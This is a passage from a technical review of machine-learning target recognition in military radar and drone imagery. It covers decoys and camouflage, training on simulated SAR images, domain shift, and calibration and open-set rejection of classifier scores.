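A decoy only has to reproduce the features that a particular sensor can detect. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes the foam and wooden drones that Russia launches at Ukraine alongside armed ones. Each carries a Luneburg lens, a ball that focuses an incoming radar wave onto a reflector on its far side, which sends the wave back the way it came. An ideal lens of radius a has a radar cross-section of

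4π³a⁴ / λ²

At a wavelength of 3 cm, a radar-reflecting lens 20 cm across has a radar cross-section of about 14 m², the same as a metal ball more than 4 m across. According to Maurin, these decoys cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million.

A single bright echo may be enough to deceive an air-defence radar. In a radar image with 0.3 m resolution, a convincing decoy tank would need reflectors in the right places and a body of about the right height. A flat picture might be enough to deceive a camera. The US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reports that Russia has painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases to attract missiles. Paint on flat concrete would not produce an aircraft's bright corners or shadow in a radar image.

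Maurin founded a company that makes decoys, so he has an interest in promoting them, but he describes their effect on automated classifiers as his own proposal and not as something he has observed. He expects a decoy to work best the first time an opponent encounters it, because a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to label it as fake.

### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, Ukrainian channels published photographs of Russian military trucks painted in black and white zebra stripes. Libertad Digital's *Rusia resucita un truco de la I Guerra Mundial* (2026) compares the pattern to dazzle camouflage, which the Royal Navy used on ships from 1917 to make their course and speed harder to judge. The stripes were apparently meant to protect the trucks from the Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine was using on supply routes far behind the front. According to RFE/RL, an operator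 selects an object, which software may already have flagged, and the drone then flies into it on its own.

Two specialists told RFE/RL that the paint could work. Geert De Cubber, of Belgium's military academy, said that stripes missing from a drone's training images would certainly affect its detector. He added that developers can't just make the software less strict, because a system trained to find military buses must not start selecting school buses. Todd Humphreys, of the University of Texas at Austin, thought the tactic might be more effective than many people realized, but not for long. Developers could retrain the software on thousands of images of striped trucks, and Russia could then change the pattern again. One truck had already appeared with black and white swirls.

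Others expected little or no effect. UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* mentions Ukrainian experts who argued that dazzle paint was meant to mislead people aiming optical rangefinders at large, distant ships, and that machine vision works differently. The objection is weak, because stripes could confuse a neural network for reasons unrelated to their original purpose.

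The role of human operators is a better reason for doubt. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години* cites the Ukrainian publication Defence Express, which pointed out that an operator using a thermal camera might not notice the paint. Libertad Digital also reports that paint colour doesn't affect thermal sensors, which detect heat from the engine. That is mostly right, but sunshine can make black stripes warmer than white ones, so the pattern might show faintly.

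None of these reports gives a measured result, such as how often the software flagged striped trucks compared with plain ones. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL only that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting. A brief effect is plausible, since recognition performance also drops sharply in radar tests when conditions are unfamiliar. A simple test would be to film the same truck from the same drone in both colour schemes and compare how often the software flags it.

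There is a little more support for the claim that the tyres Russia laid on the wings of parked bombers in 2023 hinder automatic recognition. RFE/RL quotes Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as saying that many computer vision models have difficulty recognizing a plane with tyres on its wings, though she gave no figures either.

### When the opponent adapts

An opponent can see which vehicles survive and choose what to change accordingly, whereas weather and terrain vary regardless of how well a recognition system handles them.

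A system's overall accuracy is the sum, over all conditions c, of

p(c) × a(c)

where p(c) is the share of targets in that condition and a(c) is the accuracy on them. Suppose that software recognizes 95% of plain trucks and 30% of trucks under nets, and that one truck in ten has a net. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 30, or 88.5%. If the enemy then puts nets on nine trucks in ten, accuracy falls to 36.5%, although the software is the same and both of the original measurements were correct.

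Testing each condition separately would have given warning of this, because overall accuracy can't fall below the worst a(c) if the enemy uses only tested conditions. But the enemy can also invent a condition that nobody tested, such as a new paint pattern, for which a(c) could be as low as zero. Past scores therefore set no lower limit on future ones, and a larger test set of the same conditions would only make the existing estimates more precise.

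Retraining restores accuracy only until the enemy changes the target's appearance again, so average accuracy depends on how quickly developers can retrain compared with how often the enemy makes changes. For example, software might recognize 90% of trucks in familiar paint and 40% in new paint. If the enemy repaints every four weeks and developers need three weeks to collect images and retrain, the software recognizes an average of 52.5% of trucks. If developers need only one week, the average is 77.5%.

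Adapting has drawbacks for the opponent too. Stripes make a truck conspicuous to human observers, and a crew under a net needs time to clear it before driving off. A change that works against one sensor may fail against another. Zebra paint, for example, does little to a radar image. And because a drone can miss for many reasons, the opponent may struggle to tell whether the paint saved a truck.

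## Whether simulated images and larger training sets close the gap

Retraining a network for new conditions requires images of those conditions, and developers can't collect radar images of a foreign tank in every setting. Some therefore simulate images from 3D models. Others first train a network on large numbers of unlabelled radar images, then train it to recognize vehicle types using a smaller labelled set.

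### How a simulator makes a radar image

A simulator starts with a 3D model of the vehicle, made of small flat facets. The user gives each facet a material, which determines how much of the radar wave it reflects, and chooses the azimuth and depression angle. The program then calculates which echoes return to the radar. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) compares two French programs that do this differently. MOCEM searches the model for flat plates and for corners where two or three surfaces meet, then calculates each echo from a formula. Salsa sends out a dense grid of rays, follows each one through up to five bounces, and calculates the strength and phase of the echo at the last surface.

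Both programs first produce an ideal image s, in which each echo is a single sharp point. The simulated radar image is then

|s ∗ h + n|

where h is the pattern that the real radar produces from a single point, and n is receiver noise. The operation ∗, called convolution, replaces every point in s with a copy of h, scaled to that point's strength and phase. Overlapping copies can reinforce or cancel one another, as echoes do in a real image. Random clutter fills the ground around the vehicle.

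A simulated image differs from a measured one partly because the 3D model is never exact. At MSTAR's wavelength, moving a surface 8 mm towards the radar reverses the phase of its echo, so a small error can turn a bright spot into a dim one. The programs also simplify the physics. In these experiments, neither program included waves that bend around edges. Both calculated the echoes only from the midpoint of the flight path, although a real radar's view of the vehicle changes as the radar flies past. More exact programs exist, but they are too slow to produce tens of thousands of images.

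### SAMPLE and its matched vehicles

The standard dataset for this problem is SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment), which AFRL released in 2019. It pairs each of 1,345 measured images from the MSTAR programme with a synthetic image of the same vehicle from the same angle. The images cover ten vehicle types, five of them from the public MSTAR set. Researchers usually train a network on 806 synthetic images at depression angles of 14 to 16 degrees and test it on 539 measured images at 17 degrees.

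Kim, Jang and colleagues (2024) found in *Soft Segmented Randomization* that ResNet18 got only 52.5% right after ordinary training on the synthetic images. They attribute this to differences between the synthetic and measured images in the vehicles' bright points and in the clutter. SAMPLE's synthetic ground is a single uniform rough surface, with weaker speckle than in the measured images.

Their remedy is a form of domain randomization, which randomly varies the simulated conditions during training so that real conditions are more likely to fall within the range covered in training. They fit three bell curves to the pixel brightnesses of each image. The two darker curves mostly describe clutter and shadow, and the brightest mostly describes the vehicle. For each altered copy, they add noise to the image, shift the centres of the dark curves by up to 60%, change their widths by up to 40%,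 and adjust the noisy image's brightnesses to fit the new curves. ResNet18's score rose to 94.7%. The much simpler combination of noise and random contrast achieved most of that gain, with a score of 90.3%.

Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) point out in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* that SAMPLE makes the problem look easier than it is. Its makers simulated the exact vehicles used in the test, and adjusted the 3D models using notes and photographs from the measurement campaign. The images cover only azimuths from 10 to 80 degrees, and each type is represented by a single vehicle. The makers also shifted each measured image to line up with its synthetic counterpart, which can't be done for an unknown vehicle because choosing the right counterpart requires knowing the type.

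To test how much these advantages matter, Camus and colleagues went back to the unshifted images and added other BMP2s and T72s from MSTAR. Of ten training methods from earlier work, the best had scored 91.1% on the original test, but none scored above 49.2% on the new one. Shifting the training images at random raised the best score to 66.1%. The methods still had an advantage in the new test, because the 3D models matched the test vehicles for three quarters of the training data.

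### Training on approximate 3D models

For a more realistic experiment, the same team downloaded one 3D model of each MSTAR type from the internet. The models had many errors. The ZIL131 truck was 40 cm too long and lacked its front winch, the T62's fuel barrel was too high, and a log on the back of the ZSU23/4 had the radar properties of metal. The team used MOCEM to compute 21,600 images, at every half degree of azimuth and at depression angles of 16, 17 and 18 degrees, and tested on MSTAR's 3,203 standard test chips.

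The table shows how the score rose with each added technique. The first two rows give a range because, without domain randomization, the developer has to choose a clutter brightness.

| Training on MOCEM images | Accuracy on MSTAR |
| --- | --- |
| ResNet18, ordinary training | 19.3–23.5% |
| With random shifts of position | 25.5–43.1% |
| With domain randomization | 50.5% |
| With adversarial training | 66.7% |
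| With a larger network, DenseNet121 | 73.4% |
| Averaging ten networks | 74.2% |
| Averaging over 20 shifted copies of each test chip | 75.3% |

Domain randomization here varied the resolution, clutter, noise and position, and deleted some of the vehicle's brightest points. Adversarial training adds to the training images the small pixel changes that most increase the network's error, so that the network learns not to rely on fragile details.

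The paper reports a 48-point gain over the best earlier method, but that method did not use random shifts. With random shifts, the earlier method reached 54.5%, so the fairer gain is 21 points. Some of that gain comes from the larger network.

Randomization helped largely because nobody had to guess the clutter level. The network without randomization scored 43.1% with clutter close to MSTAR's real brightness, but 25.5% with clutter 5 decibels darker. A developer who had never seen the real images would not know which level to choose. Training results would not have revealed the problem either, because the networks that failed on measured images had learned the synthetic ones without difficulty.

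Camus and colleagues also questioned the scores of networks trained on measured images. They trained an older network on MSTAR chips with only one T72 and one BMP2 in the training set. It recognized 93.4% of test chips of the same T72, but only 71.6% of chips of the other T72s. For the BMP2, the score fell from 80.5% to 67.7%. These losses are much larger than the few points other studies found for variants. The network was weak to begin with, since it scored only 80.5% on the BMP2 it was trained on, but the result is a reason to doubt that variants matter so little.

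### Better and faster simulators

In 2025, Camus and colleagues simulated images with two programs, MOCEM and Salsa, using the same downloaded 3D models and materials, and trained networks in the same way on each set. The networks scored 80.6% on MSTAR when trained on MOCEM's images, 86.4% on Salsa's and 87.9% on both. Using both programs added about 50 correctly classified chips, but it also doubled the number of training images, so the gain may not come entirely from combining two kinds of simulation. The most common error was classifying T72 tanks as the similar T62, which happened with 20% of T72s.

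Faster simulation makes it possible to vary conditions that earlier simulations held fixed. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, produced 21,600 images in about seven minutes on one graphics card. They simulated nine rough surfaces, from tarmac to extremely rugged terrain, to study echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the ground.

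| Ground in the training images | Accuracy on MSTAR |
| --- | --- |
| No echoes between vehicle and ground | 77.9% |
| Perfectly flat | 79.4% |
| One of the nine rough surfaces | 82.3–86.4% |
| A random choice among the nine | 86.5% |

Training on a mix of surfaces did as well as training on the best one, and the developer didn't have to know which one was best. Averaging five such networks gave 87%. But the MSTAR vehicles stood on similar ground, so this test can't show whether the mix helps when the real ground changes. Camus and colleagues tested a change of ground only on further synthetic images, where networks trained on one surface lost 3.7 points on the others.

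The 87% is in one way better evidence than the 99% that networks reach after training on MSTAR's own chips. The simulated clutter was random and unrelated to vehicle type, so these networks could not learn the background shortcut. They also recognized vehicles that differed from the 3D models. But the test vehicles stood in the open, at depression angles within three degrees of those in training. Most of the researchers work for Scalian DS, the company that makes both simulators. They report similar results, without scores, on another set of measured images that the people training the networks had never seen. Those images show different vehicles and come from a different radar.

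### Adaptation and generalization

Domain adaptation adjusts the network using data from the new conditions, usually without labels. Inkawhich's extra training on unlabelled ATRNet-STAR images is an example. Domain generalization means preparing the network without any data from those conditions, and domain randomization is one way to attempt this.

Another form of adaptation trains a second network to make synthetic images look measured. Camus and colleagues cite two studies that reached almost 95% this way. However, the second network must itself be trained on measured images, and one of the studies found that it couldn't improve images of vehicle types missing from its training data. This limitation is serious because developers need simulation most for vehicles they have no measured images of.

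### A bound on error in new conditions

Shai Ben-David and colleagues gave the best-known theoretical account of this problem in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010). They considered a classifier h from some family, such as all networks of a given design. If e(h) is the share of images that h gets wrong, then, leaving aside the error from finite samples,

e_new(h) ≤ e_old(h) + D + λ

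The first term, e_old(h), is the error under the training conditions, which an ordinary benchmark test measures. The second term, D, measures how much the old and new images differ for this family of classifiers. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some percentage of the old images and some percentage of the new ones, and D is the largest difference between those percentages for any pair. If two networks disagree on 1% of chips from open grass and 40% of chips from a city, D is at least 39 percentage points. Estimating D requires images from the new conditions but no labels.

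The third term, λ, is the lowest value of e_old(f) + e_new(f) for any single classifier f in the family. It is large if no classifier can do well in both the old and new conditions, for example because buildings block most of the beam. Measuring it requires labels from the new conditions.

To prove the bound, let f be the classifier that achieves λ. When h gets a new image wrong, either f is wrong too or the two disagree, so e_new(h) is at most e_new(f) plus the rate at which f and h disagree on new images. That rate is at most D higher than their disagreement rate on old images. They can disagree on an old image only if at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most e_old(h) + e_old(f) of the time. Adding these together gives the bound.

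In Shaya's scene-change test, the network was wrong on 3.2% of held-back chips from the training scenes and 77.2% of chips from new scenes, so D and λ must add up to at least 74 percentage points.

Many adaptation methods try to reduce D by training the network to produce features with the same distribution in both domains. Features are the numbers the network calculates from an image before it classifies the vehicle. This training can fail because λ may rise as D falls. Suppose synthetic tanks and measured trucks all get the feature value 1, while synthetic trucks and measured tanks all get 0. If half the vehicles in each set are tanks, the two distributions match perfectly and D is zero. A classifier that correctly labels every synthetic vehicle then misclassifies all the measured ones.

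Errors also arise when the synthetic and measured sets contain different proportions of each vehicle. Suppose half the synthetic images show tanks and the features have the same distribution in both sets. A classifier that makes no errors on the synthetic images will then call half the measured vehicles tanks. If only a tenth of those vehicles are tanks, at least 40% of its answers on the measured set must be wrong.

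*IRASNet* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested DANN, a standard alignment method, on SAMPLE. DANN trains one part of the network to predict which domain the features came from, and another part to make that prediction fail. The two domains here were synthetic images and altered copies of them, so the test was of generalization to measured images. DANN scored 91.7% on the measured images, while ResNet18 scored 96.3% with the same altered copies and no alignment. In a second test, with the same depression angles in training and test, the two scored almost the same. A map of the pixels that influenced DANN's classifications showed that it still used the clutter.

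Removing the clutter beforehand didn't help either. When Jang and colleagues cut away everything except the vehicle and its shadow, a ResNet's accuracy on measured images fell from 93.8% to 70.1%, probably because the automatic outlines missed parts of the real vehicles. Their own network, which combines alignment with training that suppresses clutter in the features, scored 97.4%. All these results come from SAMPLE, where the simulated vehicles closely match the measured ones.

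### Pretraining on radar images

More labelled data improves accuracy when training and test conditions are similar. Liu and colleagues found that, under those conditions, each doubling of the number of training chips added about the same number of percentage points. Labels are expensive, however, and pretraining is meant to reduce the number needed.

SARATR-X uses masked image modelling. The developer divides each image into small patches and hides most of them, and the network predicts the hidden patches from the visible ones. This step needs no labels because the hidden patches are the answers. The developer then discards the part of the network that makes these predictions and trains the rest on labelled vehicles.

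Speckle is a problem for this method because its random grain can't be predicted. *SARATR-X* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) trains the network to predict edges instead of pixel values. At each pixel, it calculates log(M₁/M₂), where M₁ and M₂ are the average brightness of the areas on either side. Speckle multiplies the true brightness, so differences between neighbouring areas grow with brightness, but their ratios do not. A step from 10 to 20 has the same ratio as one from 100 to 200. On a test with 25 types of vehicle, ship and aircraft and five labelled images of each, predicting these ratios gave 76.0% accuracy, compared with 64.9% for predicting pixels.

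The pretraining set has 186,600 images from 14 public datasets, but only a quarter are vehicle images, and more than three quarters of those come from either MSTAR or a single set of simulated images. Because the set includes MSTAR, the network is pretrained on the same images researchers later use to test it, though without their labels.

Pretraining helps a lot when labels are scarce. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *SAMBA*, report that SARATR-X scores 85.2% on MSTAR with one labelled chip per type, compared with less than 50% for methods from 2021 to 2024. Their own model, SAMBA, scores 89.6% with the same pretraining set as SARATR-X. These results show how few labels a pretrained network needs for MSTAR, but not how well it would do on unfamiliar ground.

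### SARATR-X on unfamiliar ground

To test whether radar pretraining makes a network rely more on the vehicle, Shaya gave SARATR-X the same masked chips as ConvNeXt. The table shows each network's accuracy in percent.

| Test | Visible part | SARATR-X | ConvNeXt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSTAR | Whole chip | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| MSTAR | Background only | 79.2 | 73.3 |
| ATRNet-STAR, random split | Whole chip | 91.3 | 90.8 |
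| ATRNet-STAR, random split | Background only | 67.5 | 63.3 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | Whole chip | 16.8 | 22.8 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | Target only | 26.1 | 30.8 |

The two networks scored almost equally on whole chips from familiar scenes. When the vehicle was removed, SARATR-X scored 4 to 6 points higher, so it had learned more from the background. On MSTAR, this could be because its pretraining included those same backgrounds, but that can't explain the result on ATRNet-STAR, which was not in the pretraining set.

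Shaya suggests that masked image modelling teaches a network to represent the texture of terrain, but did not test this. The idea is plausible because most of an MSTAR chip is ground. A tank hull covers about 600 of the chip's 16,384 pixels (4%), so most of the hidden patches contain no part of the vehicle.

The official ATRNet-STAR benchmark ranks the two networks in the opposite order, with Liu and colleagues reporting 19.5% accuracy on the new scenes for SARATR-X and 16.5% for ConvNeXt. Shaya adjusted every layer of SARATR-X during training, while Liu and colleagues kept some of the early layers fixed to limit overfitting. Shaya concludes that the ranking under a scene change depends on such choices. In both experiments, SARATR-X got at least four in five vehicles wrong.

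The benchmark also includes HiViT, which is a better comparison because it has the same design as SARATR-X but no radar pretraining. SARATR-X beat it by 9.6 points on the random split and 8.5 when the depression angle changed, but by less than 4 on new scenes and on new azimuths. Pretraining therefore helped least in the two tests where both networks scored lowest, and in the woodland SARATR-X did slightly worse than HiViT. HDANet, which learns to outline the vehicle as well as identify it, scored 33.6% on the new scenes without radar pretraining.

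If Shaya's explanation is right, hiding more of the vehicle and less of the ground during pretraining might help. SAMBA does this by hiding patches with strong echoes more often than others. With five labelled images per type, this raised its score on the 25-type test from 72.9% to 80.6%. But Wang and colleagues did not test SAMBA on new scenes or on chips with the vehicle removed, so the gain could come partly from the background.

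## Why a system can be confident and wrong

Errors on unfamiliar terrain or at new angles would do less harm if the system marked its doubtful answers, because an analyst could check those and accept the rest. Most neural networks give each answer a score between 0 and 1, which people often read as the chance that the answer is right. That reading may be roughly accurate under familiar conditions but can be far off under new ones.

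### Why every image gets a known name

For each type in its training set, a classifier calculates a raw score z. A formula called softmax then converts the raw scores into shares that add up to 1. The share for type k is

p(k) = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j)

where the sum runs over all the known types. The classifier's answer is the type with the largest share, and that share serves as its confidence. The formula has no place for "none of these". A tractor, an unfamiliar tank and an image of pure noise therefore all get the name of some known vehicle. Oveis, Giusti and colleagues, in *Extended Openmax approach for the classification of radar images*, warn that new types of target can easily confuse such a classifier.

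Suppose a network knows the T72, the BMP2 and the ZIL131, and gives an image chip of a T72 raw scores of 6, 2 and 1 for those types. Softmax converts these scores into shares, and the T72's share is 97.6%. If a combine harvester gets half the score for every type (3, 1 and 0.5), the T72's share is 82%, because softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, not on how high they are overall. If the harvester's large metal surfaces instead doubled the scores to 12, 4 and 2, the network would label it a T72 with a share of 99.96%, higher than for the real T72.

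Training doesn't correct this, because it doesn't reward features that aren't needed to tell the known types apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it photographs of dogs. The features it calculated for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats. When they tried to pick out the dogs by how far their features lay from those of the training images, the area under the ROC curve was 0.537. This area is the chance that the method scores a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

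### The Air Force missile test

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence official in the US Air Force, described a test of an experimental target recognition program (Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*). The program first received slanting views of a single surface-to-surface missile from one sensor, then data from another sensor used to look for several missiles from almost straight above. Simpson said the program was right about 25% of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90%. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

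The only source for this is an official's remark, and Simpson gave no image counts. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed, so the test can't show which change caused the errors. Military Times later wrote that the program scored 25% in real conditions, but Defense One describes only a test. The low accuracy is plausible, since Shaya's networks did about as badly when they were trained at 15 degrees and tested on vehicles at 60. The 90% is harder to assess because it could be an average score or the share of answers above some threshold.

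### When the library covers some types better than others

A fielded system's reference library usually covers some vehicles at fewer angles than others. To imitate this, Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR at two depression angles and tested them at the second. Thirty of the 40 vehicle types had 115 training chips at each angle. The other ten had 230 chips at the first angle and none at the second. Shaya repeated the experiment with a different ten types each time, until every type had been left out of the second angle's training data once.

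| First angle → test angle | Missing types, when no type has chips at the test angle | Missing types, when the other 30 do | The other 30 types | Missing types' chips labelled as one of the 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

The first three columns of figures are accuracies. At the 45-degree gap, accuracy on the missing types fell from 22.4% to 9.0% when the other 30 types had training images at the test angle. The networks assigned 89.5% of the missing types' chips to those 30 types and only 1.5% to a different missing type, so about 98% of the errors went to the 30 types. If the errors had been spread evenly over all 39 wrong types, 77% would have gone there.

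Shaya's explanation is that the angle becomes a clue to the vehicle type. Every training chip with the short shadow and strong layover of a 60-degree view shows one of the 30 covered types, so a network can reduce its training errors by lowering the scores of the other ten whenever the view looks steep. A simpler cause may also contribute. Any vehicle seen at 60 degrees resembles the covered types' 60-degree training chips, while the missing types have only 15-degree chips. The experiment does not separate these two causes.

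An operator might not notice the problem, because the networks look fairly competent on the covered types. Shaya calls the errors confident, but the published results include only label counts, which don't show how confident the networks were.

Shaya's rule defers to an analyst when the angle gap is large, regardless of the network's score, and it applies to each candidate type separately. Checking only the type that the network named would miss most of these errors, since that type usually has images at the right angle. But checking all 40 types would send every 60-degree image to the analyst, because any of them might show one of the ten types missing at that angle. A practical compromise would be to report the network's answer along with the types that can't be ruled out from the library at that angle. Shaya did not test the rule, and it doesn't protect against vehicles that are missing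 from the library altogether.

### When real targets are rare

Even a system that works exactly as well in the field as in testing can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that one chip in 1,000 holds a target, and that the system detects 95% of targets and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other chips. Among 100,000 chips, the 100 targets produce 95 alarms and the 99,900 other chips produce 999. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are real, or about 9%. In general, if π is the share of chips that hold a target, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate,

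share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Detecting every target would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 9.1%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, less than a tenth of its original value.

This problem usually doesn't show up in test sets because they contain so many targets. If 40% of the chips held targets, as in several AdaptSAPS test missions, 98% of the same system's alarms would be real. False alarms also add up as the search area grows. The system that Novak and colleagues tested in 1997 left three false alarms in 30 square kilometres. At that rate, a drone that covered 140,000 square kilometres in a day would produce 14,000 false alarms.

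The same arithmetic applies to a single score. Suppose a network is trained and tested on equal numbers of target and non-target chips, and 95% of the test chips it scores at 0.95 are targets. The odds that a chip with that score holds a target are then 19 to 1. If, in the field, only one chip in 1,000 holds a target, the odds for the same score fall to 19 to 999, a probability of about 2%.

### Measuring whether scores can be trusted

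A system is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. For example, 90% of the answers it gives with a score of 0.9 should be correct. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out that calibration is a property of averages. A system that gives every chip the same score, equal to the overall share of targets, is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which chips contain targets.

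Wise and colleagues therefore combined calibration with the ability to separate targets from other objects. In AdaptSAPS, their 2003 problem set, a system states the probability that each chip holds a target. Its score is

(E + 1 − D) / 2

To find E, the tester sorts the chips by stated probability into five bins of equal size. In each bin, the tester takes the difference between the average stated probability and the actual share of targets. E is the root mean square of the five differences. D is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random target gets a higher probability than a random non-target. Lower scores are better, and a perfect system scores 0.

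Suppose a system rates 100 chips, 40 of which hold targets.

| Bin of 20 chips | Average stated probability | Targets in the bin | Actual share of targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Second | 0.3 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Third | 0.5 | 8 | 0.4 |
| Fourth | 0.7 | 12 | 0.6 |
| Highest | 0.9 | 16 | 0.8 |

The stated probability is 0.1 too high in every bin, so E is 0.1. There are 40 × 60 = 2,400 ways to pair a target with a non-target. If the order within each bin is random, the target has the higher probability in about 2,000 of these pairs, so D is 0.83. The score is (0.1 + 1 − 0.83) / 2, or about 0.13.

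E and D are more informative separately than combined in one number, because very different systems can get the same combined score. A system that output 0.4 for every chip would have an E close to 0 and a D of 0.5, and would score 0.25. A system that ranked every target above every non-target, but had an E of 0.5, would also score 0.25. The second system is far more useful, because a developer could correct its probabilities without changing the ranking.

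Small samples also inflate E, as Wise and colleagues warn. Their standard missions have 120 chips, and they recommend scoring each quarter of a mission separately, which leaves six chips per bin. Even if a system correctly assigns each chip in such a bin a 0.5 probability of being a target, the actual share of targets will typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.2 by chance.

Few developers measure calibration. Lehmann and colleagues found no calibration metric in any of 152 papers on models for satellite and aerial imagery, and Zhou and colleagues criticized radar classification research for relying heavily on accuracy alone.

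### Correcting the scores after training

The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by the same number T. The developer picks T so that confidence matches accuracy on held-back images. With T = 2, the T72 chip's raw scores of 6, 2 and 1 become 3, 1 and 0.5, and its confidence drops from 97.6% to 82%. But a T chosen on familiar images may not make confidence match accuracy on new ones.

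Lehmann and colleagues tested this on 16 image encoders, most of them pretrained networks, using satellite and aerial images with simulated cloud and other damage. On two sets of colour images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 2 percentage points when the images were clean. Under simulated cloud, it reached 44 points for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 25 points for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Neither temperature scaling nor averaging several networks offset this increase. A third method roughly halved the gap under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

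These networks classified scenes and land cover, not vehicles in radar images, and cloud barely affects radar. But the experiment shows that a correction fitted to familiar images can fail on altered ones, and nothing about radar prevents the same failure.

### Letting the system answer "unknown"

Open-set recognition identifies the known target types and rejects everything else. One approach trains the network on examples to reject, and another measures how far an image is from the known types. Out-of-distribution detection instead flags any image that differs from the training data, even if it shows a known type. Each method depends on an assumption about the new data.

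| Method | What the system does | Assumption about new data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score threshold | Withholds answers with low scores | Wrong answers get lower scores than right ones |
| Rejection class | Learns "none of these" from examples | Unknown objects resemble the examples |
| Distance from known types | Rejects images whose features lie far from those of the named type | Unknown objects have features unlike those of any known type |
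| Out-of-distribution detection | Flags images unlike the training data | The network makes its errors on unfamiliar images |
| Conformal prediction | Lists every type that fits well enough | New images vary in the same way as the calibration images |

Score thresholds are the easiest option, but they tend to fail when conditions change. Under the heaviest simulated cloud, Lehmann and colleagues' networks averaged 15% accuracy, yet a confidence threshold withheld almost none of their answers. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) also reports confident errors when conditions changed, in tests that included cancer images from a new hospital.

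#### Training on examples to reject

*The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio, 2025) tests a method for training networks to identify ten vehicle types in radar images and reject all others. The networks were trained on simulated images, up to 250 measured images, and three other vehicle types as examples to reject. Training pushed the features towards zero for those three types and towards large values for the ten, so that small features would indicate an unknown vehicle. The test also included vehicle types that the networks had never seen.

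With 25 networks and 250 measured images, the area under the ROC curve was 0.95, which looks excellent. When the test showed only the ten known types and the networks had to name one, they got 92% right. Overall accuracy fell to 74% when the test included unknown vehicles and the networks could reject them. Much of the drop came from unknown vehicles that the networks labelled as one of two known types. With no measured images in training, overall accuracy was only 32%.

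Some developers create artificial unknowns because they can't collect examples of every object. *A Comprehensive Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition in SAR Targets* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) generates points near the boundaries between known types and adds noise to them. It reports better results than earlier methods on several radar datasets. The method assumes that real unknowns will fall in similar places, but a vehicle whose features lie in the middle of a known type's range would not.

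#### Measuring distance from known types

Openmax, which Oveis and colleagues extended for radar images, compares an image's features with those typical of each known type. It uses how extreme the difference is to estimate the chance that the image shows something unknown. This should work well when a system mistakes a building for a tank, but less well when it mistakes one type of tank for another.

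Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) found in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* that many rejection methods confidently accept unknown classes that resemble known ones. Their tests used photographs, including ones of birds and aircraft. More capable networks can make the problem worse. The paper's method, which checks whether there is enough evidence for the specific class named, reduced these errors substantially. Many vehicles also look alike on radar. Camus and colleagues' networks labelled 20% of T72s as T62s even though both were in the training data, so a T62 would probably often be accepted as a T72 if the library had no T62s.

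#### Flagging unfamiliar images

Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested whether unfamiliar radar images are the ones that networks get wrong. They trained four networks on SAMPLE's simulated chips with heavy noise added. For each new image, they measured the distance from its features to the nearest features in a reference set of such noisy chips, and flagged the image as unfamiliar if that distance was greater than for 99% of the reference chips.

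| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Classified correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated, without the added noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Measured, at about 14–17° | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Measured, at about 30°, two types only | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of objects, or random noise | 100% | no right answer possible |

The method caught every photograph and every noise image, so it could stop a system from naming a vehicle in images like these. It was much worse at predicting errors on radar images, where it flagged many simulated chips that the networks classified correctly. At 30 degrees, the network with the most flagged chips was also the most accurate of the four.

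The flags did carry some information about the measured chips at lower angles. The best network there classified 92% of unflagged chips correctly, compared with 78% of flagged ones. An analyst who checked its 432 flagged chips would have found 96 errors and 336 correct answers, but would have missed another 76 errors among the 913 unflagged chips. *TrustAgent-RFF* (2026), a paper on identifying radio transmitters, explains why flags can be wrong in both ways. A network may correctly classify a sample from new conditions, and may misclassify a familiar one that lies near the boundary between two classes.

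#### Giving a list of types instead of one

Conformal prediction offers a mathematical guarantee. The developer sets aside n labelled calibration chips and gives each a misfit score A, such as 1 minus the softmax share of its true type. For a new chip, the system tries each type y in turn, calculates the misfit A(y), and finds

p(y) = (1 + number of calibration chips with A ≥ A(y)) / (n + 1)

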